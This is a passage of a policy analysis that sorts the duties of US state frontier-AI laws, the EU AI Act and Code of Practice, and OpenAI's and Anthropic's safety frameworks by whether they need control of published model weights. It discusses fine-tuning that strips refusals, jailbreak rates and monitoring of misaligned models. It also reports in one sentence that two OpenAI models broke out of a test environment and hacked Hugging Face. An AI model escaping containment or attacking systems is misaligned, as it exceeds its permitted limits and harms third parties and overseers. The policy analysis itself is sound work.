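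The act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. A company that hosts its model could try to stay outside the act by developing elsewhere and refusing customers in the state. Publishing the weights removes that option, because anyone in New York can then download and run the model. Losing control of the weights does not change the class of any duty in the act.

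New York's oversight office can also make rules, and it may consider further "reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The act's non-exhaustive examples include providing information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office, both of which a developer that publishes its weights could do. A rule requiring monthly figures on how people use each released model would also be a reporting requirement in form, but the developer could not obtain those figures for downloaded copies. A rule requiring a shutdown switch would be much harder to justify, since the act contains no shutdown duty for the office to implement. California's Office of Emergency Services has a narrower power, to accept federal rules as substitutes for the state's incident reporting.

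### The ban that New York dropped

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was much stricter. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also required "appropriate safeguards" against that risk before deployment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed the ban under strict liability, which seems a little strong because the ban depended on whether a risk was unreasonable.

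The ban was a release-time duty, since a publisher could obey it by deciding not to publish, but it would have burdened publishers more than anything in the final act. "Deploy" in this version included using the model as well as making it available, so a host that found new evidence of danger could comply by ending the service. A publisher would have had only one chance to decide correctly, and the required testing had to consider whether others could misuse the model, modify it or combine it with other software in ways that increased the risk.

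A clause on causation would have softened this. Harm inflicted by another person would have counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the final act replaced this language with the broader standard it shares with California's law. Developers that publish their weights lost a defence against responsibility for harm caused by others, but they would mainly have needed it against the ban, which the final act also dropped. Under the final act, the broader standard chiefly increases what a developer has to assess and report.

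The December version also defined reportable incidents more broadly. They included malicious use of the weights, unauthorised use of the model and "critical failure" of controls, including those "limiting the ability to modify" the model. An event counted only if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Each time someone removed the safeguards from a sufficiently dangerous model, its publisher might have had to file a report within 72 hours of learning of it. The final duty is also conditional, but far more events would have triggered the December one.

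The remedies also changed. The December version let the attorney general seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, and ask a court for an injunction, which could not have affected model weights already downloaded. The final act allows only monetary penalties.

### Illinois

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The House had passed the bill 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of California's duties, including whistleblower protection, and adds New York's 72-hour deadline and registration requirement. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's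 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The annual audit is new. A large developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance with the act's transparency section, give the auditor the unredacted documents, and publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the results. It must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. A publisher can do all of this without access to downloaded copies of its model. But the auditor also checks whether the developer complied with its own framework, so if a publisher promised there to monitor all use of its model, the audit would record every year that it had not done so.

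Illinois also changed the definition of deployment. California and New York exclude sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation, which lets a company give outside testers early access. Illinois adds "researching" to that exception. A company could try to argue that an open release was for research, so it had not deployed the model and owed no transparency report. The argument looks weak if anyone may use the weights for any purpose, but stronger if the licence permits only research.

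### Bills and proposals elsewhere

In early 2026 the *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* listed Michigan's HB 4668, Massachusetts' S 2630 and Connecticut's SB 5 as active, under the same category code as New York's RAISE Act. It listed several more Illinois bills under that code. By Levi and colleagues' July count, only California, New York and Illinois had enacted such laws. A map caption in MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) names New Jersey beside California and New York, which does not fit that count and may be a slip. In August, Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) also listed two Virginia bills on independent organisations that would verify AI.

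Two of the other Illinois bills are designed differently. The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (HB 4705) would extend the framework idea to large chatbot providers, with published safety plans, incident reports and audits, which are again mostly duties about documents. SB 3444 would treat a developer with a suitable safety protocol as meeting one of the bill's requirements if the developer agrees to be bound by the safety rules adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act. Classifying that requirement would therefore mean classifying the European rules too.

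The demand for shutdown powers has come mainly from governors and Congress. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an order that revived parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In it he asks experts to consider a shutoff but does not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Hochul said the same month that New York could look into one too, Spangler reported. In November Newsom followed with policy recommendations, and the headline of LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes a switch that halts releases. A developer that publishes its weights could obey an order to halt a release but not an order to halt a model it had already released, so whether it could comply with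 a future bill depends on which of these the bill requires.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed more specific wording in Congress. Their bill would require developers to maintain the ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down a covered AI system", according to Lieu's office, as quoted by Spangler. That wording lacks a limit like SB 1047's "controlled by a developer". Unless the bill's definition of a covered system supplies one, the duty would extend to downloaded copies, and no publisher could perform it. The draft Senate bill that would override state AI laws also includes a duty of care for AI companies, according to Stan. That duty could cover a publisher's decision to release a model, but a court or a more detailed text would have to settle what care the publisher owes afterwards.

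### The tally

The next table counts the duties in the three enacted laws, leaving out the optional federal routes. It splits them as finely as the SB 53 table does. Registration and payment count as two duties, and the Illinois audit counts as three: hiring the auditor, publishing the results and keeping the report. Splitting the provisions differently would change the totals, but not the finding that no duty in the statutory text depends on the developer keeping control of its model weights.

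| Class | California | New York | Illinois | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release-time | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Continuing, without control | 9 | 8 | 14 | 31 |
| Conditional | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Control-dependent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No class until someone splits up the framework | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 19 | 46 |

All six conditional duties are duties to report incidents, and they are limited by what the developer knows. The three unclassified duties require a developer to comply with its own framework. None of the three laws requires a developer to shut down, patch or monitor a model it has released, so a large developer would have such a duty under them only if it had written one into its framework.

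## Sorting the EU rules for general-purpose AI with systemic risk

Taken one by one, the EU's duties for the most capable models are less strict on open-weight developers than they first appear, though more of them depend on vague words than in California or New York. The EU rules look harder on these developers than the three state laws do because they apply for a model's whole life, including its use by other people, and provide for withdrawing and even recalling a model. Those provisions can make compliance seem impossible for a company that has published its weights.

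### What the AI Act requires

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, and Article 55 adds duties for providers of systemic-risk models. Articles 52 and 54 contain two smaller duties.

| Article | What the provider must do | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 52(1) | "Notify" the Commission within two weeks that a model meets the threshold | Release-time |
| 53(1)(a) | "Draw up and keep up-to-date" technical documentation for regulators | Continuing, without control |
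| 53(1)(b) | The same for companies that build on the model | Continuing, without control |
| 53(1)(c) | "Put in place a policy" on copyright | Continuing, without control |
| 53(1)(d) | Publish a summary of the training content, with updates | Continuing, without control |
| 54 | If based outside the EU, "appoint" a representative there before release | Release-time |
| 55(1)(a) | "Perform model evaluation" | Continuing, without control |
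| 55(1)(b) | "Assess" systemic risks | Continuing, without control |
| 55(1)(b) | "Mitigate" systemic risks | Conditional |
| 55(1)(c) | "Keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents without undue delay | Conditional |
| 55(1)(d) | Ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | Conditional |

The duty to mitigate was the hardest to classify. As reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, it covers risks from the development, the placing on the market "or the use" of a model, with no limiting word such as "appropriate". A recital, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, does however mention "appropriate measures" along the model's lifecycle. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that measures should be "effective, adequate, and proportionate". Neither has the force of an article, and only the EU's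 Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the Guidelines.

The same Guidelines define a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run and continuing through the model's "development, market availability, and use". People may keep using a published model for as long as anyone has a copy, so its provider may have to keep assessing it long after losing interest in it.

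Open-source developers are exempt from the two documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative. To qualify, they must publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. A licence that requires extra permission above a certain number of monthly users does not qualify. The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, whatever their licence. Extending it to them would help their developers little, because a developer can perform all three duties without control of the weights.

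A licence can also shift legal duties to another company. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from the distribution and use of its model, and another company builds the model into a product that it sells there, the Guidelines treat that second company as the provider. The exclusion doesn't stop anyone in Europe from running the weights. Under New York's act, a publisher cannot shift its duties this way.

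### Signatories and enforcement

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice describes one way to comply with Article 55. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Mistral, Amazon, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Cohere among the signatories, and all six have published model weights. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign. The list does not include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.AI, so most of the leading Chinese open-weight developers are outside the Code.

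Companies that have not signed the Code are still subject to the Act if they offer their models in the EU. According to the Guidelines, they must show how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Providers of models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The 10^25 threshold may also change,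 since the European Commission describes it as under review.

### The Code, measure by measure

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten commitments containing 32 measures in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The glossary gives two common words unusual meanings, and both meanings affect the sorting.

The first is "including", which in the Code introduces the minimum that a signatory must do. Examples in the Code follow "e.g." instead. In SB 1047, a phrase after "including" was often just an example.

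The second is "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. This definition refers to the purpose and not to the developer's means, so the word does not excuse a developer from what it cannot do, though most readers would expect it to. If only a filter on every copy would make a model's risk acceptable, the filter is "appropriate", and a developer that cannot impose it on downloaders should not publish the model.

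The table gives each measure one row, or several if the actions it requires belong to different classes. A signatory must repeat much of its risk assessment when its report on a model needs an update. The table classifies the first assessment as release-time and lists the repeats under Measure 7.6.

| Measure | What the signatory must do | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | "Create" a safety framework and approve it before release | Release-time |
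| 1.2 | "Implement the processes and measures outlined in their Framework" | None until someone splits up the framework |
| 1.2 | Run "lighter-touch model evaluations" at set trigger points | Continuing, without control |
| 1.2 | Keep mitigating risk, including "addressing serious incidents as appropriate" | Conditional |
| 1.3 | Assess the framework "every 12 months" and update it | Continuing, without control |
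| 1.3 | Assess it sooner on "reasonable grounds to believe" that it is failing | Conditional |
| 1.4 | "Provide" the EU's AI Office with the framework and its updates | Continuing, without control |
| 2.1 | "Identify" the model's systemic risks | Release-time |
| 2.2 | "Develop" scenarios for each risk | Release-time |
| 3.1 | "Gather" relevant information that is not about one model | Release-time |
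| 3.2 | "Conduct" state-of-the-art evaluations | Release-time |
| 3.3 | Model the ways in which each risk could "materialise" | Release-time |
| 3.4 | "Estimate the probability and severity of harm" | Release-time |
| 3.5 | "Conduct appropriate post-market monitoring" | Continuing, without control |
| 3.5 | Monitor the model in AI systems that "Signatories themselves provide and/or deploy" | Conditional |
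| 3.5 | Give outside evaluators "adequate free access" | Continuing, without control |
| 4.1 | "Apply" criteria to decide whether the risks are acceptable | Release-time |
| 4.2 | "Only proceed" with release if they are | Release-time |
| 4.2 | Otherwise restrict, "withdraw, or recall the model, as necessary" | Conditional |
| 5.1 | Build safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" | Release-time |
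| 5.1 | Keep "appropriate" safeguards in place "along the entire model lifecycle" | Conditional |
| 6.1 | "Define" which attackers the model's security must stop | Release-time |
| 6.2 | "Implement" security that stops them | Release-time |
| 7.1 | Describe the model and its intended behaviour in a report | Release-time |
| 7.2 | Give "a detailed justification" for accepting the risks | Release-time |
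| 7.3 | Document the risk assessment and the mitigations | Release-time |
| 7.4 | Attach "any available reports" by outside evaluators | Release-time |
| 7.5 | Explain "material changes in the systemic risk landscape" | Release-time |
| 7.6 | "Update" the report on "reasonable grounds to believe" that events have undermined the justification | Conditional |
| 7.6 | Send an update "at least every six months" for the most capable models | Continuing, without control |
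| 7.7 | "Provide" the AI Office with the report and its updates | Continuing, without control |
| 8.1 | "Clearly define responsibilities" for risk | Continuing, without control |
| 8.2 | "Oversee the allocation of resources" to the people responsible | Continuing, without control |
| 8.3 | "Promote a healthy risk culture" | Continuing, without control |
| 9.1 | "Review" public sources for incidents and help others report them | Continuing, without control |
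| 9.2 | "Report" the facts of an incident "to the best of their knowledge" | Conditional |
| 9.3 | Report within 2 to 15 days after they "become aware" of the model's involvement | Conditional |
| 9.4 | "Keep" incident records for at least five years | Continuing, without control |
| 10.1 | "Draw up and keep up-to-date" detailed technical records | Continuing, without control |
| 10.1 | Describe the model's integration into AI systems "insofar as the Signatory is aware" | Conditional |
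| 10.2 | "Publish" summaries of the framework and the report where necessary | Continuing, without control |

### Monitoring without logs

Post-market monitoring may be easier than it sounds for a developer that has published its weights, because Measure 3.5 only requires signatories to gather information about the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Affordances are what a model's surroundings let it do, such as the tools it can use. Samwald and colleagues list eleven example methods, which a signatory must take into account but does not have to adopt.

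Nine of the eleven need no usage logs:

- collecting feedback from users
- providing anonymous reporting channels
- providing forms for reporting incidents
- paying bounties to people who find faults
- setting up community evaluations and public leaderboards
- talking to the people the model affects
- watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media for patterns of use
- supporting outside research on the model
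- collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions

Only a host can fully use the other two, which are logging inputs and outputs and monitoring things outsiders cannot see, such as hidden reasoning. The Code limits its example of such monitoring to models that are not available for download. Community evaluation and outside research probably work better with open weights, since researchers can examine the model's internals without asking permission.

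These methods find what people report or leave in public. They would probably miss someone who quietly used a downloaded model to plan an attack, whereas a host might have noticed the requests. A publisher can therefore carry out the duty but will learn less from it. A signatory that also offers the model in its own product must monitor it there, so the table lists that duty in a separate, conditional row.

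Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to the model, and allows them to do so by making the weights downloadable. Publishing the weights therefore satisfies most of this duty. However, evaluators must also get the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse requests, which the developer may not have published. And because access must be free, evaluators who cannot afford the hardware to run a large model may need more help than a free download.

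The glossary ends the monitoring at "the retirement of the model from being made available on the market", but it is unclear when that happens once the weights have been published. A developer that hosts its model can retire it by switching it off. A developer that has published the weights can delete its download page, but cloud companies may go on selling access to the model and others may repost the file. If only the developer's own supply counts, it could stop monitoring a week after release by deleting the page, even with many copies still in use. If anyone's commercial supply counts, the monitoring might go on for decades.

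The first reading fits the word "retirement" better, since it is the developer who retires a model. The second fits the purpose of the chapter better, and the Code says its measures should be interpreted according to their purpose. A cautious developer would keep monitoring while companies still sell access to the model. The choice of reading affects how long the duty lasts, but not which class it belongs to. The duty to keep technical documentation avoids this ambiguity because it ends at a fixed point, ten years after release at the earliest.

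### "Withdraw, or recall the model, as necessary"

Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed with developing, supplying or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon won't be, the signatory must take appropriate measures to make them acceptable "prior to proceeding". It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again.

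Before release, a publisher can meet this requirement in full by withholding the weights. After release, it can restrict the model by changing the licence for new users and withdraw it by taking the file down, but it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

This duty is conditional rather than control-dependent because it includes the words "or" and "as necessary". A signatory that has published its weights and then finds a serious danger can stop supplying the model until the risks are acceptable, which seems to satisfy "prior to proceeding". Without those words, the signatory would have to recall the model.

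The classification could fail, however, if the Commission took a necessary withdrawal to mean one that makes the risk acceptable. If the risk comes from copies already in circulation, taking the file down achieves little and only a recall would be enough. The glossary also defines "use" of a model as use by the signatory "or other actors". Read literally, this would bar a signatory from proceeding with other people's use of a model whose risks are unacceptable. The milder reading is probably right, because a company does not normally "proceed" with something a stranger does on their own computer. But a publisher relies here on two short phrases. California's and New York's laws contain no comparable duty.

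### Safeguards that have to survive fine-tuning

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The special meaning of "including" makes this robustness compulsory. The measure's examples of adversarial pressure are fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model answers something it should refuse).

Signatories must also take the model's "release and distribution strategy" into account. In one sense, this excuses an open-weight developer from safeguards it cannot enforce, such as filters on other people's machines, because filters are only one of the measure's examples. The developer can still apply other examples from the measure, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse and offering safety tools to other developers.

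But the same wording makes the robustness requirement stricter for a developer that publishes its weights. Attackers can try to jailbreak a hosted model, but they can fine-tune it only if the host offers that service, and the host can then inspect their data. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune them in private for as long as they like. A safeguard robust enough for a hosted model may therefore be far too weak for a published one, and how well any safeguard resists such attacks has to be tested experimentally.

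In the Code, "sufficiently" robust means robust enough to make the risks acceptable, so a model that could not do much harm even without safeguards needs little robustness. A more dangerous model whose safeguards are easy to remove would fail this test, and its developer would have to withhold the weights. Measure 5.1 also includes an intermediate option, withholding the weights "initially" and expanding access gradually based on monitoring. For example, a developer could host the model for some months, study the logs and then decide whether to publish the weights.

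The commitment still applies "along the entire model lifecycle" after release. A developer that has published the weights can post a better version or new safety tools, but it cannot add a safeguard to existing copies. Posting these updates is enough if the Commission agrees that "appropriate" safeguards depend on how the developer released the model. The table lists the duty as conditional because, without the word "appropriate" and the reference to release strategy, it would extend to every copy.

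### Security until publication

Commitment 6, on protecting weights from theft, is the Code's clearest example of a duty that takes account of open release. Signatories must maintain their security measures until the model's weights "are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". Without this end point, some of the measures would make no sense after an open release. For example, no company could keep the required registry of every device and location that stores the weights once anyone could download them.

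The commitment also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one downloadable model, presumably because a thief gains nothing by stealing a weaker model than the one they can download for free. Many smaller developers would therefore never have to meet the Code's security standards, even before release.

This exemption lets a company relax the security of its hosted model once another developer publishes a better one. If open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimates for cyber capabilities, a hosted model might need this protection for less than a year. The measure does not specify whether "inferior" means inferior overall or in every dangerous field. The second, stricter reading makes more sense, because a hosted model that was weaker at most tasks but stronger in virology would still be worth stealing.

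Most developers keep some versions of a published model private, such as the helpful-only version or a larger model from which they made the released one. On the better reading, publishing one version ends the security duty only for the published weights. This is not obvious, because many versions count as the same "model" under the glossary. But the glossary also allows the word to mean the relevant version where the context requires, and the detailed security rules cover "unreleased model parameters".

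The exemption for inferior models probably does not cover the unpublished versions either. A helpful-only version is usually about as capable as the published one, and therefore not inferior. Securing it may achieve little if anyone can train the refusals out of the published weights, but securing a larger unpublished model matters a great deal. The developer holds every copy of these versions, so its duty to secure them continues whether or not it controls the published weights.

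### New reports and strangers' modifications

Before release, a signatory must send the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires the signatory to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. One example is a material change in the model's capabilities "through further post-training", meaning training after the main run. The measure does not specify who does the training.

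The Guidelines treat further development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle, but say "different considerations apply" when someone else modifies the model. That person becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification changes the model significantly. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the threshold for a systemic-risk model. The Commission acknowledges that almost nobody who fine-tunes a published model will use that much compute.

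Smaller modifications therefore leave the original developer as the only provider. Whether it must update its report depends on what the report already covered. The Code requires evaluators to match the skills of likely attackers, and the developer must leave a safety margin for safeguards that others might circumvent or deactivate. If the developer's report already accounted for people removing the model's refusals, an "uncensored" copy posted a week later doesn't undermine the report's explanation. If an outsider finds a cheap way to make the model much better at designing pathogens than the evaluators thought possible, that explanation no longer holds, and the developer must update the report once it has reasonable grounds to believe this.

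A publisher can write that update without access to the stranger's copy. The measure also requires a signatory to finish the update before a deliberate change to the model goes on the market. A signatory can't do that for a change it hasn't heard of, so this requirement must refer to the signatory's own changes.

A host whose customers fine-tune its model might count as the one modifying it. In a footnote, the Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who has modified a model, and gives fine-tuning through an API as its example. A publisher runs much less risk of this because it does not control what downloaders do.

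Signatories must make the six-monthly update only for their most capable models, and not for a model whose capabilities, propensities and affordances have stayed the same. A publisher may still have to make the update even if the published weights have not changed, because the tools used with them do change.

### Incident reports with missing evidence

The EU's definition of a serious incident is much wider than California's. It covers a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law, if the model led to them "directly or indirectly". The first report is due within two days for infrastructure disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm. Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement.

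Unlike California's law, the Code requires signatories to look for incidents. They must review sources such as police and media reports, social media and research papers, and tell users and downstream companies where to report incidents. A publisher can do all of this, but would find it harder to complete the incident report, which must eventually include a root cause analysis covering the model's inputs and outputs. A host can look these up, while a publisher has to ask whoever ran the model, who may be a criminal. However, signatories need only provide this information "to the best of their knowledge", and may record that some is missing.

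Logs do not guarantee that regulators hear of an incident promptly. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

A publisher may also find it hard to resolve an incident. Signatories must send an interim report at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days afterwards. An incident counts as resolved when the signatory has "adopted corrective measures" to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related risks. If adopting measures is enough, taking down the file and posting a corrected version should qualify. If the measures have to work on copies already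 in use, the publisher could have to report every four weeks indefinitely. The wording favours the first reading, and the publisher could still write the reports under the second.

### A request to recall published weights

The Commission also has powers outside the Code, which cover companies that did not sign it. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may, where necessary and appropriate, request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with such a request. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider of a systemic-risk model offers adequate commitments, it can make them binding and close the case.

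In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the products that companies build around models, but it does not define them for models. The 2026 amendments left the definitions unchanged, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows. Withdrawal is "any measure aiming to prevent" a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Once deployers have a system, recall is any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, or aiming to take it out of service or disable it. Deployers are people and organisations that use a system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

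A court would probably apply these definitions to models, and the word "aiming" would then matter a lot. A publisher could not disable downloaded copies, but it could take measures aiming to do so, such as announcing the danger, asking users to delete the file, contacting the companies it knows to be using the model and switching off its own servers. It can comply with a recall request if an honest attempt is enough, but not if the Commission demands that the copies actually stop running. In the second case, the request would create a duty that depends on control of the weights.

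Article 101 gives providers some protection from fines, because it applies only if they acted intentionally or negligently. A provider that published its model and tried everything in its power could argue that it did neither. The Commission could reply that publishing a model the provider could never recall was itself negligent, and that argument would be strongest if the provider's own tests had shown the danger.

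An honest attempt would still achieve much less than the same request to a host. A host can stop its model everywhere within minutes. For a published model, the outcome depends on who has the copies:

| Where the copy is | What a request to the developer could achieve |
|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | The developer can switch it off |
| The developer's download page | The developer can remove the file, which stops new downloads there |
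| A cloud company that sells access | The company may cooperate if the developer asks |
| A business that runs the model itself | The business may delete it if the notice reaches it |
| A page where a stranger has reposted the file | The site may remove it if asked, but others can post it again |
| A private computer | Nothing, unless the owner chooses to delete the file |

The request would have the most effect on companies with a reputation to protect and the least on the people most likely to misuse the model. The Commission cannot send the same request to a cloud company that only hosts someone else's model, because Article 93 covers only providers. Other laws may apply to that company, but Article 93 is weak against copies already in circulation. It is much more useful in the days before or just after a release, when few people have the file. Past withdrawals of published models give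 some idea of how quickly that period ends.

### The EU tally

The next table counts the duties in the two tables above. Most of the Code's rows spell out duties in the Act, so adding the two columns would count those duties twice.

| Class | AI Act | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Release-time | 2 | 17 |
| Continuing, without control | 6 | 14 |
| Conditional | 3 | 9 |
| Control-dependent | 0 | 0 |
| No class until someone splits up the framework | 0 | 1 |
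| Total | 11 | 41 |

As in the three American states, no standing duty in the Code depends on control of the weights. The states' conditional duties all depend on what the developer knows, but only five of the Code's nine do. A sixth depends on whether the signatory runs the model in its own systems. The other three, on addressing incidents, withdrawal or recall, and safeguards after release, depend on the meaning of "appropriate" or "as necessary". The Commission could make these three depend on control of the weights just by reading those terms strictly.

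## Sorting the developers' own safety frameworks

Four of the duties tallied above are still unclassified because each requires a developer to carry out its own safety framework, and what that involves depends on what the developer wrote in it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and xAI, but not Mistral or any Chinese developer. The frameworks share several elements, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for the weights and safeguards on deployment. At least five of the companies (OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere) have published weights, so a company can promise to guard its weights and still publish some of them.

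The frameworks change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026, so anyone who sorts a framework should note which version they used.

### Safeguards above a danger threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in September 2026, sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. It covers three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In biology and chemistry, for example, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so this rule is a release-time duty, like the ban that New York dropped.

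It is harder to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. For each plausible way of misusing the model, OpenAI has to be able to make at least one of three claims:

- robustness: users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model
- usage monitoring: OpenAI would catch or stop them before the harm reached an unacceptable scale
- trust-based access: the people who have access will not use the model that way

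OpenAI lists thirteen safeguards that could support these claims. It calls the list illustrative, so none of them is an obligation, but the list is a fair guide to what the company expects to rely on. Three of the four robustness safeguards are built into the weights before release: training the model to refuse, removing dangerous knowledge from it, and hardening it against jailbreaks. The fourth is steering the model's internal activity while it runs, which only whoever is running the model can do.

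A developer that published its model weights could still build up contacts with the police as a monitoring safeguard, but it could not scan requests, block answers, investigate suspicious use or ban accounts. The access safeguards include widening access in stages, which the developer could do before publishing the weights. After that, it could no longer check users' identities, reserve the most powerful features for trusted customers or cap anyone's requests.

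A publisher can therefore rely only on the robustness claim, which has to hold against people who can train the refusals out of the model. It would have to show that the knowledge is missing from the weights and that an attacker could not cheaply restore it. Otherwise it could publish only models below the High level. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary critical of restrictions on open models, observes that OpenAI approved the release of gpt-oss partly because the model was less capable than the best closed ones.

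OpenAI lists another fifteen safeguards against a misaligned model, one that does harm without anyone asking it to. Seven are finished before release, and most of them train the model to follow instructions and avoid unnecessary risks. The other eight depend on whoever runs the model, and include a second AI that monitors the model's actions, human approval for some steps, and limits on internet access.

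Losing control of the weights matters less for these eight than for the safeguards against misuse. Someone who downloads a model to commit a crime will switch off the filter, but someone who worries that the model might delete their files has good reason to keep the restrictions on. A developer that publishes its weights can supply the tools but cannot make anyone use them, and they can take a lot of computing power to run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed to monitor the company's own training and test runs at roughly 20% of what those runs use.

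Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attaches its most concrete safeguards to models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises input and output filters with exemptions for trusted users, test attacks, bounties for finding jailbreaks, threat intelligence, and security for the weights. At the policy's highest threshold, for models that could automate AI research, most of the promises concern what happens inside Anthropic, such as logging all critical development work and researching new ways to secure that work.

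The next table sorts the safeguards on OpenAI's two lists and in Anthropic's plan, counting repeated items once. It treats each safeguard as if the company had promised it without qualification.

| Class | OpenAI, misuse | OpenAI, misaligned model | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release-time | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Continuing, without control | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Control-dependent | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 15 | 12 |

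These numbers understate how much Anthropic depends on control. Only its filters and access rules require the model to be hosted, but its test attacks, bounties and threat intelligence serve largely to find ways around the filters. When someone reports a new jailbreak, Anthropic can update the filter for every customer. A developer that had published its weights could pay the same bounty, but it could not fix the flaw in existing copies.

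The numbers also cover only two companies, both of which earn their money mainly by hosting their models. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and xAI have written their own frameworks, and sorting those could give different results.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model, shows how the two kinds of safeguard work together. Released in September 2026, it was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To deal with requests that the model doesn't refuse, about one in twelve in those tests, OpenAI added classifiers, stricter limits for accounts it considers risky, monitoring across several conversations, a vetted programme for advanced security work and a response team on call day and night.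 None of these additions would protect a downloaded copy, which would have only the trained refusals, and someone could remove those.

For a developer that has published its weights, the hardest promise to keep would be to suspend a released model that turns out to be dangerous. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework expressly makes that promise. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds evidence that they are failing, and measures how fast it patches known jailbreaks. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing deployment.

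### What the frameworks require before publishing weights

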